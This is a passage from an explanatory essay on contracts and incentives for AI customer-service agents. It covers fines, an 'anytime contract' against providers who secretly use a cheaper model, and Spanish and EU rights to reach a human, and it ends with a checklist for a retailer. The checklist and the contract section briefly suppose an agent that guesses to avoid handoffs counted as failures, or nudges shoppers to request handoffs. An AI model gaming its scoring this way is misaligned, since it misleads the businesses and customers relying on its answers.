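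Their proof that a matching fine leads to the right amount of checking assumes that employees are neutral about risk, that the chance of an audit is fixed and that the company can collect the fine. The proof doesn't show that employees will withhold the right amount of work, and there is reason to think they will withhold too much. Suppose correct work is worth $400, defective work does $400 of damage, and the employee's bonus is 20% of the value. Work is worth delivering if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct, but the employee would deliver it only if the chance were above 83%, because they bear all of the expected damage and receive only a fifth of the gain. Full liability makes a vendor too cautious for the same reason.

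The fine in OutcomeShare also falls on the employee, not the AI provider. A company that used it without changing the provider's contract would make its staff responsible for errors that the provider had little reason to prevent.

### Contracts for clients who may leave

Most customers can cancel an AI service after a bad week, and this can undermine payment by results. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly send tasks to a cheaper, worse model. The customer sees only whether each task succeeds, and can leave at any time.

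If the client pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the model that reaches a success most cheaply. In the paper's data on coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. Reaching one success therefore cost 2.8 times as much with Opus.

A contract that pays a large sum only if every task succeeds works well over a fixed period. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure, so the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use a more expensive model.

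The paper's *anytime contract* pays a fixed sum when the client leaves if the results up to then are at least as likely with the good model as with the cheap one. With these two models, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the cheap model by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies them by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The client pays if the product of these factors is 1 or less, which requires a success rate of at least 56%. The provider gets nothing after one success and one failure, which give 1.05, but is paid after two successes and one failure, which give 0.86.

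If the client leaves at the first failure, a provider using the good model now gets paid 37% of the time, and one using the cheap model 25%. With a large enough payment, that difference justifies the extra cost of the good model. But an honest provider would still go unpaid 63% of the time, which few would accept. Velasevic and colleagues show how to relax the test so that honest providers get paid more often, but the client then has to offer a larger sum.

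The contract assumes that the client can dictate terms and measure quality at each step, and that the provider chooses between two ways of working. It guards against the client leaving at the worst possible moment, which real clients may not do. The exact version also requires knowing how both models perform. A simpler version needs only a promised level of quality, and keeps a running score of the evidence that the provider has fallen below it.

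The hidden choice in the model is the use of a cheaper AI model, not a missed handoff. A retailer could adapt the test to its agent, but it would have to decide how to score handoffs. Counting them as failures would give the agent a new reason to guess. The retailer could avoid this by counting a handoff as a success whenever the agent's chance of being right was below 85%, but it would need its own estimate of that chance, such as the agent's past accuracy on the same kind of question.

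### Legal rights to reach a human

Some governments are making one kind of stop compulsory, and Spain has gone furthest. *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) lets companies use AI in customer service but gives customers access to a trained person if they want one. The law covers companies that have at least 250 workers or exceed certain financial limits, such as €50 million in annual turnover, and providers of basic services whatever their size. It took effect on 28 December 2025, and according to the law firm Monlex, companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

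The law also requires companies to answer calls within three minutes on average, according to Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026), while Monlex advises its clients to measure whether they answer 95% within three minutes. An accredited auditor must check the company's quality measurements every year, but a vendor's containment rate usually gets no such check.

The European Union has only proposed a right to a human contact person. Before the proposal was published, Inside Privacy, a legal blog, noted that EU consumers had no general right to demand human contact when dealing with a chatbot, although a chatbot couldn't be a company's only contact channel. The Commission proposed the new right in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the Austrian Social Democrats quickly welcomed it (SPÖ, 2026). Parliament and the member states haven't yet taken positions,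 and the act would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The consumer advocate Elliott (2026) reports in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that US states are passing laws to guarantee access to a real person, and criticises Washington for leaving some consumers stuck in AI chat loops. A company with customers in several states has to check each state's law.

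The best argument for such a right is that companies don't bear all the harm when a customer can't reach a human. According to the Spanish law's preamble, consumer authorities receive many complaints that better customer service would have resolved. Customers who can't leave over a tiresome first tier of support gain the most. The right is also popular. In a Zendesk survey, 84% of consumers said human help should always be available.

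Industry objects to the duplication as well as the expense. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, argued that existing EU law already guarantees human oversight where companies use automation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the gap Inside Privacy describes. The expense depends on how many shoppers ask for a person. Suppose that in January a tenth of the 550 shoppers whose questions the agent should answer insist on one. The retailer pays $330 for the extra handoffs, which prevent about $62 of harm, so total costs rise by about 8%. If all 550 insisted, total costs would rise by 81%. A three-minute limit raises costs further, because the retailer has to staff its phones for the busiest hour.

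Those figures probably overstate the net cost, since people whose answers are wrong have more reason to ask for a person, and some shoppers value talking to one. But the right only helps people who think to ask, and none of the 20 shoppers with a wrong answer about headphones would do so until they returned the parcel. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the wider proposal for leaving too much of the work to users.

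### A checklist for the retailer

1. **Set a threshold for each kind of question.** With a $6 handoff and $40 of harm, the agent should hand over disputed charges and returns under an exception, and answer the rest.
2. **Measure the silent cases before agreeing on a price.** A handoff fee of 94 cents is right if the vendor bills 60% of wrong answers, and far too high if wrong answers also cost it business.
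3. **Choose a fee the retailer can police.** If staff can check one answer in 20, pay $1.25 per conversation and charge 60 cents per handoff and $80 per error found. If the vendor refuses, pay $1 per resolution and about 87 cents per handoff, with clawback for wrong answers.
4. **Say what a handoff must contain.** The worker should receive the draft answer and the doubtful fact, such as whether the headphones count as earphones.
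5. **Transfer anyone who asks.** Don't charge the vendor for these handoffs, but read a sample to see whether the agent is prompting shoppers to ask.
6. **Compare rates by kind of question.** An overall rate of 20% in November and 45% in January can come from the same well-set agent.
7. **Keep the right to reopen the price.** The vendor should supply a log of every stop and give notice before it changes the model or the threshold.
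8. **Let clawback outlast the contract.** Sixty days would cover most parcels that the warehouse sends back.
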